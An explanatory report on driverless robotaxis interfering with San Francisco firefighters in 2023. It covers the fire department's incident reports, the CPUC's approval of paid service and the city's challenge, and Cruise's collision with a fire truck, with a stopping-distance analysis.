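# Automated vehicles at emergency scenes and interference with first responders

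## What an emergency scene asks of a driver and how automated cars are tested

An automated vehicle has an onboard system that drives it without a human driver within set conditions, such as a single city in ordinary weather. A robotaxi is an automated vehicle that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a rival fleet in San Francisco until late 2023. Robotaxis have entered fire scenes, driven over hoses and blocked ambulances. Ordinary cars with driver assistance, which steer and control their speed while a human supervises, have hit parked fire trucks and police cars since at least 2018.

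Most of these incidents happened at or near an emergency scene, the stretch of street that first responders (firefighters, paramedics and police) take over and mark with their vehicles, hoses, tape, cones, flares and people. No map shows the scene in advance, and it can change shape several times before responders clear it.

### How a fire crew takes over a street

A building fire usually brings two kinds of truck. The engine carries hose, a pump and a limited tank of water. The ladder truck carries a long powered ladder and a set of portable ones. According to IFSTA's *Positioning Apparatus*, a textbook chapter for fire truck drivers, many departments make the engine leave the best spot to the ladder truck, because a crew can add more hose but can't lengthen the ladder. If there is no sign of fire on arrival, the engine pulls past the front of the building, which also gives the crew a view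 of three sides. The ladder truck needs a gap behind it as well, because on many models the portable ladders slide out of the back, and that gap can look like free road to a passing driver. Montgomery County Fire and Rescue Service's *Engine Company Positioning At Emergency Incidents* (2019), a Maryland training module, includes the same advice on positioning.

Trucks that arrive later often stop about a block short and wait for orders, so a driver may meet a fire engine standing in a street with no fire. In the Cambridge Fire Department's *Positioning Aerial Ladders for Rescue* (2023), Massachusetts trainers warn that the usual layout may change if crews have to bring somebody down the ladder.

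Crews lay hose on the road when they connect an engine to a hydrant. *Company Performance Standard No. 2* (2009), from California's San Ramon Valley Fire Protection District, describes one common method. The engine stops about ten feet past a hydrant on its way to the fire. A firefighter climbs off, pulls down enough four-inch hose to reach the hydrant and anchors it there. The driver continues when the firefighter signals, and the hose feeds out onto the street behind the engine. At the fire, the driver sets the brake, engages the pump, connects the hose and reports that the line is ready for water. When the hydrant is opened, the hose fills with water under pressure and becomes what is called a charged hose line.

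IFSTA recommends laying this hose along the side of the street where possible, because a crew can hardly move a large line once it is charged, and later trucks may damage it if they drive over it. The hose does not always end up there. In one of Montgomery County's examples, an engine parked at right angles to the curb to reach a hydrant and closed the street to every truck behind it. The trainers also ask drivers to think about which of the engine's water inlets to use, because the choice may determine whether the hose blocks the road.

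Fire crews work fast because fires grow quickly. In a drill from Huntley Fire Protection District's *1410 Drills Instructors Guide*, which follows a national training standard, two engine crews have three and a half minutes to lay 300 feet of supply hose, stretch two more 150-foot lines and get all of them flowing properly. In fire experiments by NIST, the federal standards institute, five-person crews that arrived early faced a fire of about 1.1 megawatts, roughly the output of one armchair burning at its peak. Two-person crews that arrived later faced 2.1 megawatts, close to the point at which the whole test room would have ignited.

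Responders first control traffic by blocking lanes with their trucks. The Emergency Responder Safety Institute's *Traffic Incident Management Area* lists "position blocking vehicle" first in its checklist for the first fifteen minutes, and IFSTA advises crews to block the lanes they are working in plus one more. Flares and cones come afterwards, in no guaranteed order. Caltrans' *Control of Traffic Through Traffic Incident Management Areas* (2026), a chapter of California's traffic control manual, lets responders start with whatever devices they have on hand. If they start with flares, they should add cones or similar devices as soon as practical. Caltrans considers a proper lane closure with such devices generally impractical for incidents of under 30 minutes, so some scenes never have cones. The chapter has no rule for tape, though responders use it. It describes flashing lights as a warning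 that provides "no effective traffic control". The lights alert drivers to trouble ahead but don't show them which way to go.

Early in an incident, responders normally direct traffic by hand, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). Later, uniformed police or trained flaggers may take over. San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials told state regulators in August 2023 that police and the transport agency's parking control officers do this work in the city (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*). They said that eye contact, simple gestures and a few words in person were much faster than any substitute the robotaxi companies offered.

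### Five duties of a driver

At an emergency scene, a driver must yield to approaching emergency vehicles, stay out of the scene, keep off fire hoses, follow a person directing traffic over a traffic signal, and leave when told. California's rules matter most here because many robotaxi incidents happened in San Francisco.

When an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on and at least one red lamp lit, *Vehicle Code section 21806*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires drivers to pull over immediately to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay there until the vehicle has passed. Stopping wherever the car happens to be does not comply. According to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, a driver already in an intersection should continue through it and then pull over. Section 22500, which appears in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), separately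 bans stopping in an intersection, on a crosswalk or within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway, unless the driver is avoiding a conflict with other traffic or following an officer's directions.

The rule against entering an emergency scene is probably stricter than many motorists realize. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21707* bars ordinary vehicles from the block where a fire department is handling an emergency, or from the area within 300 feet of the emergency if the nearest intersection is farther away than that. The ban applies even without tape or cones and lasts until the fire official in charge indicates that the emergency is over. Crossing a pattern of cones or flares is a separate offense under *Vehicle Code section 2818*, also on Public.Law. But section 21707 also requires officials to try not to shut off congested traffic completely, and it lets police and firefighters direct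 vehicles in. A driver may therefore be barred from a street until an officer or firefighter waves them in.

Nobody may drive over or damage a fire department's hose unless protective ramps known as jumpers cover it, according to Public.Law's text of *Vehicle Code section 21708*. Human drivers break this rule too. At a fire in Paso Robles on December 9, 2023, several drivers ignored the emergency vehicles placed to deter traffic and struck the supply hose from a hydrant across the street, which damaged the hose and delayed the water, according to a fire department statement in KEYT's *Fire officials warn drivers to watch for driving over fire hoses* (2023). A fair judgment of automated vehicles has to compare them with how people actually drive, not with perfect human conduct.

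Under *Vehicle Code section 21462* on Public.Law, drivers must obey traffic lights unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise. The California DMV says drivers should follow orders from police, traffic officers and firefighters even when those orders conflict with signs, signals or laws. A driver may therefore have to stop at a green light or go through a red one in response to a hand signal.

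Leaving when told rests on the same authority. The California Highway Patrol's guidance for officers lists the power to close off a dangerous area (Penal Code section 409.5) and the offense of disobeying a traffic officer (Vehicle Code section 2800). Leaving is listed separately among the five because a car may have to move even if it has done everything right so far. For example, a car that pulled over correctly for the first engine can be exactly where the ladder truck needs to stop two minutes later.

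### Who is driving

Driver assistance and automated driving can look alike to a bystander. The usual way to tell them apart is a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could). Tesla Autopilot, a Level 2 system, steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and step in whenever the system gets something wrong, so all five duties stay with the driver.

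A Waymo robotaxi operates at Level 4, which means the system does all the driving within its permitted area and conditions, and a passenger has no duty to watch or intervene. The software must therefore perform the five duties, and the company that deployed it is responsible for how well it does so. When robotaxis arrived, it was unsettled how to enforce this. Nicholson and colleagues told the regulators in 2023 that a human driver who fails to yield pays $490 and receives a point on their license, and argued that a robotaxi's violations should count against the company's permission to operate.

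The difference is a practical one for a firefighter as well. A car on Autopilot has somebody inside to shout at.

### How an automated vehicle drives, and how it stops

Engineers usually describe automated driving as a loop of three steps that the computer repeats many times a second. In perception, the software uses data from cameras and, on many vehicles, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to work out what is around the car, where each object is and how fast it is moving. It also compares this with a detailed map. In prediction, it estimates what each person and vehicle is likely to do over the next several seconds, often as a set of possible paths with a probability for each. In planning, it compares possible paths for the car and picks one that avoids collisions, follows the traffic rules and makes progress toward the destination. Some newer systems merge these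 steps into one large neural network, but the division is still useful for locating a failure.

Suppose a robotaxi turns a corner and there is a charged hose across its lane. The perception software has to detect a tube about four inches high, which could pass for a shadow or a strip of fresh tar, and label it as something to avoid. The prediction software has to predict the movement of a firefighter who is walking backward beside it, dragging more hose, and who is not crossing the street or heading anywhere a pedestrian normally goes. The planning software has to choose a maneuver when every path forward crosses the hose, and the right one may be to reverse or to turn around across a double yellow line. A car can recognize the hose and still fail at planning by parking in front of it.

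When the system cannot safely continue a trip, because a sensor has failed or the situation is outside what it can handle, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Depending on the fault and the road, the car might pull into a parking space, reach the shoulder or halt in its lane. The aim is to reduce the risk of a crash, and on an ordinary street, stopping with the hazard lights on does that fairly well. But a minimal risk condition doesn't have to leave room for an ambulance to pass. A robotaxi can reach one by stopping in the middle of an intersection, which violates section 22500.

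Before or after it stops, the car can also call for remote assistance from company staff, who advise it when it is uncertain or stuck. A staff member looks at the camera feeds and might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around. The onboard system still steers and brakes, whereas in remote driving a person operates the controls over a data link. In 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger service, asked the companies to explain why, if their remote staff did not take over the driving in emergencies. Reaching remote staff takes time, and a police officer directing a whole intersection cannot safely walk away to talk to them about one car.

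### Scenario libraries and concrete scenarios

Test drives on public roads can take a long time to encounter rare situations, and rehearsing dangerous ones there puts people at risk. Developers therefore run much of their testing in simulation, using a stored collection of traffic situations called a scenario library. Engineers draw some of these situations from recordings of real drives and some from crash reports, and write others from scratch. Each test uses a concrete scenario, in which every position, speed and time is fixed, so that engineers can repeat it on each new version of the software and compare the results.

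A car cutting in on a highway is a standard example. The automated vehicle travels at 65 mph. Another car, 100 feet ahead in the next lane and doing 50 mph, starts to move over and takes three seconds to complete the lane change. The automated vehicle is 15 mph faster, or 22 feet per second, so if it held its speed, the gap would shrink by 66 feet, to 34. Braking at that moment at about 0.2 g, which is firm but ordinary, would just match the other car's speed before contact. Waiting one more second would cut the gap to 12 feet and raise the necessary braking to about 0.6 g, effectively an emergency stop. Engineers might count the test as a pass if the cars never touch, or they might also require a minimum gap.

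Engineers can turn this one case into many by changing the starting gap, the speed difference and the length of the lane change. Ten values for each give 1,000 concrete scenarios, which a computer can run overnight. This method suits cut-ins because a few numbers describe them well and more examples can be found on any busy highway. Such tests give poor coverage of the layouts that responders improvise.

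## San Francisco Fire Department reports of 2023

In April 2022, San Francisco firefighters began filing written reports about driverless cars that got in their way. By August 8, 2023, they had filed 55, most of them that spring and summer, according to the news site Mission Local (2023). The reports became the city's main evidence that August, when the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had to decide whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour.

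### Who wrote the reports

The City of San Francisco (2023) filed the reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, along with a sworn declaration by Darius Luttropp, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, describing the reporting procedure. The crews involved wrote the reports, usually after the emergency was over and sometimes a few days later. They were instructed to file one whenever an automated vehicle changed what they would normally have done or did something they considered dangerous. Each report went up the chain of command to Luttropp, and officers could add notes along the way.

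At first, crews reported these incidents on the department's Unusual Occurrence form, which covers any odd event in the field. On June 5, 2023, the department introduced a separate Autonomous Vehicle Incident form because there were so many reports and it wanted to simplify filing. The new form has fields for the company, the license plate and the company's response time. By then officers were losing patience. One had called the incidents "a daily problem" in April, and another had written "number 3 today!" under an April 26 report.

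Nicholson and colleagues, who presented the city's case to the CPUC, sorted the incidents into five categories: a car stopped in the path of crews traveling to an emergency, stopped in front of a fire station, came into contact or near contact with people or equipment, drove into the middle of an operation, or drove unpredictably near one. Many incidents fit more than one category. About two thirds of those in the city's file involve Cruise cars, and nearly all the rest involve Waymo's.

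### Cars that entered the scene

On January 22, 2023, a crew was fighting a fire in the 1300 block of Hayes Street when a driverless Cruise car rolled toward the firefighters and their hoses. One firefighter shouted at it twice and banged on the hood, but it kept coming. "I smashed the window and the vehicle stopped," the firefighter wrote in the report, which Mission Local (2023) obtained. Most drivers would have stopped for any one of the hoses, the crew or a person pounding on the hood. The incident was both an intrusion and a near miss. Mission Local does not say how long the car then stayed.

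Two days later, Engine 36 stood in the middle of the street at Laguna and Hayes with all its emergency lights on, marking the edge of the scene, while its crew put out a fire on the sidewalk. According to the report in the City of San Francisco's file, a Cruise car approached quickly, drove past the engine, and stopped on the crew's hose, between the engine and the crew. The firefighters couldn't move the car. An officer reached a Cruise operator through the car's intercom, and it took another five minutes to get the car off the hose, which was undamaged.

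On March 21, a windstorm brought down trees across the city. On Clay Street, the trees pulled down the heavy overhead wires that power the city's trolleybuses. The transit agency cut the power, but the wires still hung low over the road, so Engine 41's crew closed the 1400 block with caution tape and folding warning signs at both ends. Shortly before 10 p.m., two Cruise cars drove uphill through the first tape, caught a wire on their roof equipment, kept going and broke through the second tape. The wire tightened as the street rose and stopped the cars in the next intersection. Two Cruise employees arrived, took manual control and backed the cars half a block downhill to free them. The report does not record how long the incident lasted.

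The software did not treat the two lines of tape and the signs as a closure, keep the cars from hitting a thick wire in their path, or stop them when they began to drag it. Most people would have recognized that a taped-off block full of fallen trees was closed. The officer who wrote the report noted that the incident would have been much more dangerous if the wire had been live.

On August 5, firefighters had stretched 150 feet of hose toward a burning car at the Legion of Honor, an art museum, when a Waymo turned onto the street and stopped between the fire and the engine. They had to carry a charged hose around it while they fought the fire. The report includes no mention of tape or cones, but the Waymo failed to respond to the burning car, the engine and the people working between them. Crew members eventually got in, switched it to manual mode and drove it out of the way. The form lists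 the company's response time as 25 minutes.

### A damaged hose and a distracted spotter

At 3:55 p.m. on May 9, a Cruise car drove over several lengths of hose in front of Station 2 on Powell Street. It also ran over a gorter and a wye, two fittings that let a crew feed several smaller hoses from a large one. The car stopped when firefighters walked up to it. An officer estimated the damage at several thousand dollars. This appears to be the incident that Luttropp said happened during a drill, in which case the hoses were not needed for a fire. The report doesn't show how long it took to clear the car because a clerical error puts the arrival of Cruise's representative at 1:15 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the car hit the hose.

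The obvious explanation is that the software failed to recognize the hose as an obstacle, but it may have detected the hose and driven over it anyway. An earlier report describes a driverless car at a fire on Funston Avenue in June 2022 that came to a complete stop at a set of charged hoses, then accelerated to 10 or 15 mph and drove across them. Its software may have detected the hoses and still planned a path over them, or the car may have stopped for another reason, such as a stop sign, without detecting them. Only the car's logs could show which happened.

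Luttropp explained in his declaration that a car driving over a fire hose can injure people even if the hose isn't damaged. A dry hose can wrap around the car's axle and sweep firefighters off their feet. A charged hose can burst and cut off the water, or roll when the car crosses it and injure someone nearby.

An automated vehicle can also cause damage without touching anything. On the night of June 12, 2023, Engine 18 was reversing along Lincoln Way after a crash, in lanes that the police had closed. Two firefighters guided the driver while their officer stood in the road and signaled traffic from the other direction to stop. The human drivers stopped, but a Cruise car drove straight toward the officer, who had to get out of its way. One of the two guides turned to look, and the engine backed into an empty parked car. The crew did not record when the Cruise car left. This is probably the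 clearest example of the fifth category, unpredictable driving nearby, because the car distracted a firefighter.

### Blocked stations, streets and ladders

Station 2 had two more incidents in June. On June 5, a Waymo stopped in front of the engine bay as a call came in for someone short of breath. The passenger got out and walked away, and a Waymo employee needed more than two minutes to get the car moving. On June 7, a different Waymo parked in front of the same bay during a call about a fall, and it took over eight minutes to get the car into manual mode so that it could be moved. Of all the cues in these reports, a fire station is the hardest to excuse missing, because its location is fixed and Waymo could have marked its driveway on the map in advance.

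On a narrow street, a robotaxi that stops for an emergency vehicle can delay it more than one that keeps driving. On June 15, Rescue 2 was heading to a medical call with lights and siren on when a Waymo responded by stopping in front of it on Julian Avenue, leaving no room to pass. The Waymo's three occupants got out, but the car stayed where it was. Rescue 2 backed out to 16th Street and took another route, which delayed it by about four minutes.

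Truck 11's crew had faced the same problem on Roanoke Street in April. Their officer asked Waymo's remote employee to direct the car into a driveway beside it. The employee said, "yes, I understand," but the car did not move.

The most serious case of a blocked route was probably on Post Street near Larkin, at 3:50 a.m. on July 14. Truck 5 arrived to find fire coming out of a top-floor window of a fully occupied apartment building. A Cruise car had stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on, blocking both places where the truck could have raised its main ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds for the car to move, then parked on the far side of the street, where the ladder was no use. The Cruise car drove off once the truck was out of its way.

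The time it takes to clear a vehicle is a poor measure of the harm it causes. The Cruise vehicle may have blocked Truck 5 for less than a minute, but the crew lost its ladder position for the start of the fire. The May 6 report describes a Cruise vehicle that mostly just sat behind a battalion chief's car on Bush Street for about 20 minutes.

Some responders had to switch off their warning lights to get a car moving. When a Waymo stopped in front of a fire engine on Interstate 280, the crew turned off its lights so that the car would not stay stopped in freeway traffic. Engine 1's crew did the same on Falmouth Street on June 24, without success. On August 6, after a crash that involved a police officer, crews on Cesar Chavez Street shut off their lights and police moved the patrol car shielding the scene so that a Cruise could reset and turn away.

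At a CPUC meeting on August 7, 2023, Greg Dieterich, Cruise's general manager for San Francisco, described rules that partly explain the interference (CPUC, *Reporters' Transcript*, 2023). He said Cruise cars pulled over for an emergency vehicle behind them or in the oncoming lane. They stopped before the next intersection if they detected a siren but could not see its source. In rare cases, they stopped in their lane. These rules suit an ambulance that passes within seconds but work badly when a fire engine has already arrived and its lights will flash for an hour.

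### How reliable the reports are

Crews had standing instructions to file reports, but nobody outside the department checked whether they did. Luttropp believed they often didn't, because firefighters had more urgent things to do, so the true number of incidents was probably higher. On April 26, a senior officer wrote that he was telling battalion chiefs to make sure their crews reported incidents, so some of the increase in reports after that date must come from better reporting. The companies were also running more cars, and running them by day. The rising count therefore doesn't show that the cars were getting worse.

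There were slightly fewer incidents than forms. Luttropp declared that there were nearly 60 reports through August 11, but at least four incidents appear twice in the file, including the one on Lincoln Way, which the crew had to report again on the new form.

The reports give only the fire department's side, and busy responders estimated the speeds and distances. Some independent evidence supports the reports. Police body camera footage described by Mission Local shows a Waymo creeping toward a charged water line at a fatal explosion and fire on February 9, 2023, while an officer shouted at it to stay and put a lit flare in front of it. Officers eventually got it into park in the middle of the intersection. According to Nicholson and colleagues, when the city reviewed a sample of its incidents with the two companies that summer, both attributed some to errors by their own remote staff. Those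 explanations suggest that the incidents did happen.

The bigger problem is that the reports give a count of incidents without a total from which to calculate a rate. The companies did not disclose how often their cars impeded responders, and California's regulators did not collect that figure. The city had a wider tally of almost 600 incidents since driverless service began, reported by residents, transit operators and other city employees. It included illegal turns and erratic driving as well as stops, and June 2023 had the most incidents. That tally also can't be used to calculate a rate, and many of the people who reported incidents could not tell a Cruise from a Waymo.

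At the August 7 meeting, Cruise said its cars had encountered emergency scenes 168,000 times between January 1 and July 18. About two dozen fire department reports from that period name Cruise, or about one for every 7,000 encounters. If crews reported only a tenth of incidents, the rate would be about one in 700.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Cruise had driven almost 2.1 million miles in the city in that time, so it was counting an encounter every 12 or 13 miles. Waymo told the commissioners that its cars met an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles, so the two companies were evidently counting different things.

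Most of the fire department reports involve Cruise, which claimed to have driven about ten times as many driverless miles in San Francisco as all its competitors combined. If that is right, Waymo had several times as many reports per mile. However, the mileage claim comes from a competitor of Waymo, and Cruise ran about 300 cars at night but only 100 by day, when traffic is heavier and a stopped car is more likely to block someone.

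The biggest gap in the record is the lack of a comparison with human drivers. The instruction to file reports covered only automated vehicles, so there are no equivalent reports on people who blocked fire engines or drove through tape. Cruise told the CPUC that its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in similar conditions, but most of the 55 reports involve no crash. Luttropp said that human drivers "almost always listen" when firefighters tell them to move. He also described an incident some years earlier in which a human driver's car caught a hose in its axle and knocked down a firefighter, who suffered a traumatic brain injury. That was worse than anything in the robotaxi reports.

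A handful of reports describe human drivers and robotaxis facing the same scene at the same moment, which is the closest thing to a fair test. On Lincoln Way, a Cruise car failed to stop for an officer even though the human drivers did. On June 11, drivers on Leavenworth Street waited while Truck 3 crossed against a red light, but a Cruise car coming up the hill entered the intersection and stopped a few feet from the truck's rear wheels. On Oak Street in May, frustrated drivers honked at three Cruise cars that had stopped beside a crash scene and did not move on a green light. Crews wrote these reports because the robotaxis had failed, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they do show that the cues were clear enough for ordinary drivers on those occasions.

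The reports are good evidence that robotaxis repeatedly interfered with emergency work in ways that most drivers would not have. They are weak evidence of how often this happened, and none shows that a patient or resident was harmed as a result. Several of the calls were false alarms or were canceled before the delay could matter.

### The case before the CPUC

At the commissioners' August 7 meeting, three days before their vote, fire chief Jeanine Nicholson presented a slide that listed 50 reports. She raised the number to 55 because five more had come in over the weekend. She said that she was not against the technology but that the cars were "not ready for prime time", and that a fire can double in size in one minute. She also said that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles". Her crews had spent up to half an hour at a time watching over a stuck car.

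Both companies responded mainly by citing their safety records. Cruise said it had driven more than 3 million miles and that none of the issues had harmed a passenger. Waymo said the overwhelming majority of its encounters with emergency vehicles went smoothly and that it had already changed its software in response to incidents the fire department had raised. They also described how they tested their cars and trained responders to deal with them. Three days later, Connecticut Public (2023) reported that neither company had directly explained why its cars reacted to emergency vehicles as they did.

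The companies themselves counted few incidents involving first responders. Cruise retrieved stuck cars 177 times between January 1 and July 18, and a keyword search of those records found two cases that involved them. Cruise said responders were able to get around the car in both cases. Waymo counted 58 retrievals on passenger trips in the first half of the year, with first responders present at four.

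Commissioner Darcie Houck asked how the few incidents the companies had reported fit with the fire department's much longer list. Prashanthi Raman of Cruise replied that nobody had defined an "unexpected stop", so the company had written its own definition at short notice and had not checked every entry. Julia Friedlander, who handled automated driving policy for the city's transportation agency, had already given a more useful answer, which was that the companies had not recorded any of the sample incidents the city had discussed with them as a retrieval or a minimal risk condition.

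According to the April 18 report from Howard Street, a Cruise vehicle drove into an active fire scene, stopped ten feet behind Engine 36, and left by itself after about ten minutes. Cruise told the commissioners that its cars got through 98 to 99 percent of emergency scenes autonomously, and the Howard Street incident may well count as a success by that measure.

The companies and the city disagreed about the trend. Cruise said it needed one retrieval per 30,000 miles in June, compared with an average of about one per 11,500 since January, and Waymo reported an 80 percent drop in its rate. The city said incidents were rising every month. Both can be true if the fleets grew faster than the cars improved, because the companies reported rates and the city reported the total number of incidents, which is what affects fire crews.

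The city asked the companies to draw exclusion zones around emergencies faster. These are areas on the fleet's map that its cars must avoid. It also wanted the cars to recognize tape, cones and wires better, and it wanted responders to help evaluate the fixes, with the companies paying the city's costs for that work. Above all, it wanted cars to obey a responder's direction immediately. According to Mission Local, Friedlander said a responder's call to one of the companies could go unanswered for several minutes. Luttropp added that firefighters often have no phone with them at a scene. Nicole Jones, a police commander, pointed out that California had authorized 41 companies to operate automated vehicles, which could mean a different phone number and procedure for each.

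San Francisco's main request to the CPUC was to measure performance and expand service in steps, allowing each step only if public data showed that the cars could avoid interfering with responders. This would have solved much of the evidence problem, because the companies would have had to publish the missing counts. Two years later, the county transportation authority proposed a framework for step-by-step permits of this kind (SFCTA, 2025).

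### The vote and the city's challenge

*CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco* (Curry, 2023) reported that, at a commissioner's request, the CPUC postponed a vote planned for July. On August 10, the commission approved both companies' applications three to one. Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner in charge of the proceeding, voted against, and a fifth commissioner was absent. John Reynolds, who voted in favor, had been a lawyer at Cruise until 2021. He had stayed out of decisions on automated vehicles for his first year on the commission and said that he no longer needed to.

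The effect of the vote was disputed. *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that both companies could already carry passengers throughout the city at any hour, as long as they didn't charge for all of those rides. On that reading, the decision was about fares, and the city had to explain why fares alone would put more cars on the street. Cruise had made the same argument on August 7, telling the commissioners that the DMV had already cleared it to operate at full scale.

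The city gave its explanation on August 16, when it asked the CPUC to suspend the approvals. In its motion on Cruise, *San Francisco's Motion to Stay Resolution Approving Authorization* (2023), the city argued that the right to charge for rides gives a company a reason to expand. It quoted Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, who had told investors in July that San Francisco could absorb several thousand of the company's cars. Cruise had 390 at the time, and Vogt expected several times that many within six months. This seems a reasonable answer to the law firm's question, since few companies would run thousands of cars for free.

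In the rest of the motion, the city made two legal claims. The first was that the CPUC had abused its discretion, because it acknowledged in its resolution that Cruise cars had interfered with first responders but set no condition requiring improvement. The commission had relied on the DMV's approval of where and when the cars could drive, and the city replied that the CPUC could set stricter limits for passenger services. The second claim was that the commission had skipped the environmental review that California law requires for decisions that may have significant effects. State guidelines for those reviews list inadequate emergency access among the effects to study, so the fire department's reports were also evidence for this claim.

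The city also argued that it could not police the cars itself. A California ticket for a moving violation requires a driver who can sign a promise to appear in court. Waymo had told the commissioners that it had received citations, including one for obstruction, and paid them. Friedlander replied that the city could issue parking tickets to an empty car but had no working process for moving violations.

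The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled on three streets in the dense North Beach neighborhood. Cruise blamed a music festival more than four miles away for overloading the wireless connection between the cars and their remote staff. The city cited the incident in its motion as an example of what expansion would bring. The companies also relied on remote assistance to get cars out of emergency scenes, and a large emergency can overload phone networks too.

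Davis Wright Tremaine thought the challenge was unlikely to succeed, mostly because the three commissioners who voted yes had already said they had considered public safety. The city still applied for a rehearing in September. Its application cited a new incident from August 17, when a Cruise vehicle collided with a fire truck that was on its way to an emergency (City of San Francisco, 2023). By then, Cruise had also agreed with the DMV to halve its operating fleet (SFCTA, 2023).

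## The Cruise collision with a fire truck in August 2023

On the night of August 17, 2023, a fire truck answering an emergency call hit a Cruise robotaxi with a passenger inside. The robotaxi had not stopped soon enough, whereas most of the fire department's earlier reports concerned cars that had stopped in the wrong place. The CPUC had approved Cruise's expansion of paid rides a week earlier, and the city had challenged that decision the day before the collision.

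### The crash at Turk and Polk

The crash happened at Turk and Polk Streets in the Tenderloin, near City Hall. Police said it occurred at 10:23 p.m., according to KTVU's *Cruise will comply with DMV request to cut fleet in half*. They also said the truck was in "Code 3" mode, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023). Its siren and lights were on, including a steady red light facing forward.

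Cruise said its car entered the intersection on a green light. Videos described in ABC7 News' *Driverless Cruise car struck by SF firetruck, injuring passenger, company says* (2023) show the truck apparently heading south in the northbound lane. Polk runs north and south, so the truck was on Polk and the robotaxi was crossing on Turk. Consistent with the videos, Cruise said the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get past the red light.

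The truck hit the side of the car, setting off its airbags, and a woman in the back seat bumped her head, according to CBS News' *Driverless robotaxi crashes with fire truck in San Francisco; Passenger injured*. A firefighter at the scene said the robotaxi had not yielded. ABC7 News reported that a firefighter told police, "It looked like it lurched." That could describe a car braking hard or pulling away from the light, which would point to different failures.

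It is unclear how badly the passenger was hurt. Cruise said the next day that an ambulance had taken her away with what it believed were "non-severe injuries". But the crash report Cruise had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, lists a serious injury. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed this out in *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency* (2023). The company may have learned more after its first statement.

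Koopman also found that the crash, Cruise's most prominent of the summer, was missing from the California DMV's public database. He identified 39 crashes of driverless Cruise cars from July and August 2023 in federal records, and 31 of them, including seven with a known or possible injury, did not appear in the state database. The DMV required crash reports from companies testing cars but not from those that had moved on to commercial deployment, so Cruise may not have broken any rule.

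A driver with a green light must still yield to a fire truck. ABC7 News noted that the fire department also has a duty to make sure an intersection is clear before a truck goes through. Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, said he was waiting for the police to determine fault.

### What Cruise said went wrong

Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), posted the day after the crash, gives the company's preliminary account. The car's software identified the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise, and identified the truck almost as soon as it came into view. Buildings hid the truck until it was very close to the intersection, and its position in the oncoming lane made its path harder to work out. The software detected the risk of a collision and braked, which slowed the car but did not prevent the crash.

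The post gives no times, speeds or distances, so the account is hard to assess. If the siren became "distinguishable from the background noise" ten seconds before the crash, the software had plenty of warning and didn't use it, but if that happened only half a second before, the car's microphones or siren detection gave it almost no warning.

Ten days before the collision, Cruise's Greg Dieterich had told the CPUC that a Cruise car stops before an intersection when it detects a siren from a vehicle it cannot see. That rule seems to fit the situation at Turk and Polk exactly, since the truck was behind a building. Either the car detected the siren in time and the rule failed, or it detected the siren too late for the rule to help. The buildings do little to explain either possibility, because a siren can be heard around a corner.

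An automated car must determine where a siren is coming from as well as detect it, because the right response depends on the direction. Waymo (2017) gave the example of a car that pulls over for a siren behind it but yields at an intersection for a siren ahead. A computer can estimate the direction by comparing when the sound reaches different microphones. This is harder on a street lined with buildings, which block the direct sound and reflect the rest, so the siren may seem to come from a wall across the street. A car that detects a nearby siren can still slow down without determining its direction.

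Even when the fire truck is in plain sight, an automated vehicle must still predict its movement. Prediction software can usually rely on traffic rules because most drivers follow them. A vehicle facing a red light will probably stop, and one in a northbound lane will probably go north. A fire truck on an emergency call may lawfully pass the red light and drive against the direction of the lane. Even if it had correctly identified the fire truck, software that expected it to follow the usual rules would have predicted a stop at the light, and might have had no predefined path for a southbound vehicle in a northbound lane.

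Cruise's point about the oncoming lane therefore believably describes the difficulty, but it is a poor defense. Fortune (2023) called it "little excuse". Fire trucks routinely use the oncoming lane to get around stopped traffic. An ABC7 News crew filmed one doing so at the same intersection the next afternoon, and a Cruise car there did not stop completely until the truck had passed it.

### How much warning the car needed

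A rough calculation shows how little time the car would have had if it relied on sight alone. Cruise's post does not give either vehicle's speed, so the inputs here are assumptions:

- Both vehicles are traveling at 25 mph, or 36.7 feet per second.
- The car takes 0.5 seconds to detect the truck, decide to stop and apply the brakes.
- It then brakes at 0.7 g (22.5 feet per second squared), a hard stop on dry pavement.

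The car travels 18 feet before the brakes take hold. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 36.7² ÷ (2 × 22.5), which is about 30 feet. In total, the car needs 48 feet to stop. At 25 mph it covers that distance in 1.3 seconds, so it must detect the truck at least 1.3 seconds before it would otherwise reach the truck's path.

Whether the car can see the truck in time to stop depends on the building at the corner. If the corner is 20 feet from each vehicle's line of travel and the two are on course to collide at equal speeds, the building blocks the view between them until both are 40 feet from the point where their paths cross. The car needs 48 feet to stop. Braking as hard as it could, it would still be moving at about 13 mph when it reached the truck's path, which is at least consistent with Cruise's description of a car that slowed but could not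 avoid the crash.

The table compares this case with a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and with a robotaxi that has already slowed to 17.5 mph because of the siren. The truck's speed and the building's position are the same in every case.

| Driver | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance from the truck's path when the truck appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 25 mph | 48 feet | 40 feet |
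| Human driver | 25 mph | 85 feet | 40 feet |
| Robotaxi slowed by the siren | 17.5 mph | 27 feet | 34 feet |

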